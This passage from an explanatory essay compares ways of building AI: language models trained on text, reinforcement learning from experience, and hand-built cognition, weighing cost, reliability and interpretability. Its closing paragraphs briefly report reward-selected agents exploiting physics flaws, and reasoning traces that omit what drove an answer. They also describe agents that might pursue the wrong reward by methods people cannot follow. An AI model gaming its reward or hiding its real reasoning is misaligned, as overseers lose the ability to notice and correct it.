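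Sans, in *Entry #3*, accuses them of dismissing profound challenges and of using speculative language that encourages people to see AI as more human than it is. Sutton, in a talk described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), said language models lack a basic ability, which is to generate new knowledge through experience. He showed a baby exploring its toys as an example.

Since then, developers have adopted much of the method while still training on text. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes reinforcement learning as the technology behind the new reasoning models, and systems such as Agent-World generate tasks for language models to practise on. These models begin with human knowledge, then learn from success and failure. Silver wants to move further away from human text. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), he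 has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which was reportedly raising about $1 billion in its first funding round.

Combining text with reward makes sense because text carries so much information. Turing saw that a pupil can't learn more from rewards than the information they contain. The result of a game that ends in a win or a loss gives at most one bit about how well the agent played. If each word of a text is as hard to guess as one of 32 equally likely words, it carries five bits, and a 500-word page carries 2,500. An agent also learns from what it observes during a game, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, text is a much faster way to acquire what people already know, and reward is most valuable where text is wrong or missing.

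### Cost, reliability and understanding

Building cognition by hand takes little computation but a great deal of skilled labour. Clune thought that putting all the parts together might take an effort like the Apollo programme. Text was easy for developers to obtain because people had already written it, but the supply is limited and training on it takes enormous computing power. Selection in a simulation can generate new experience indefinitely. Selection in the real world requires waiting for results, as Silver and Sutton concede of drug trials, and failed experiments can do damage.

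The routes also tend to fail in different ways. A hand-written program fails when it meets a case its designers didn't foresee, and someone can often find the missing rule. A language model gives a fluent answer to almost anything, including questions people usually get wrong. A system selected for reward may find a method its designers would reject, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they exploited flaws in the physics. It can also be brittle. Lake and colleagues expected that just changing the colours in Frostbite would ruin DQN's play.

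Designers understand best what they wrote themselves, but this advantage is limited in LeCun's plan. The design shows which module predicts and which one chooses, but what each module learns is as obscure as the contents of any other network. Clune accepts that an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a machine whose workings nobody understands. Partly for this reason, he thinks building minds by hand is worthwhile even if another method succeeds first.

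Developers can read the reasoning of language models that reason in words, although it may leave out what determined the answer. Silver and Sutton expect systems that learn from experience to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and they admit that this could make AI harder to interpret. They hope that people will notice when an agent is pursuing the wrong reward and correct it before it does serious harm. This is much harder when an agent pursues a goal for years by methods people can't follow than when the harm is visible early.
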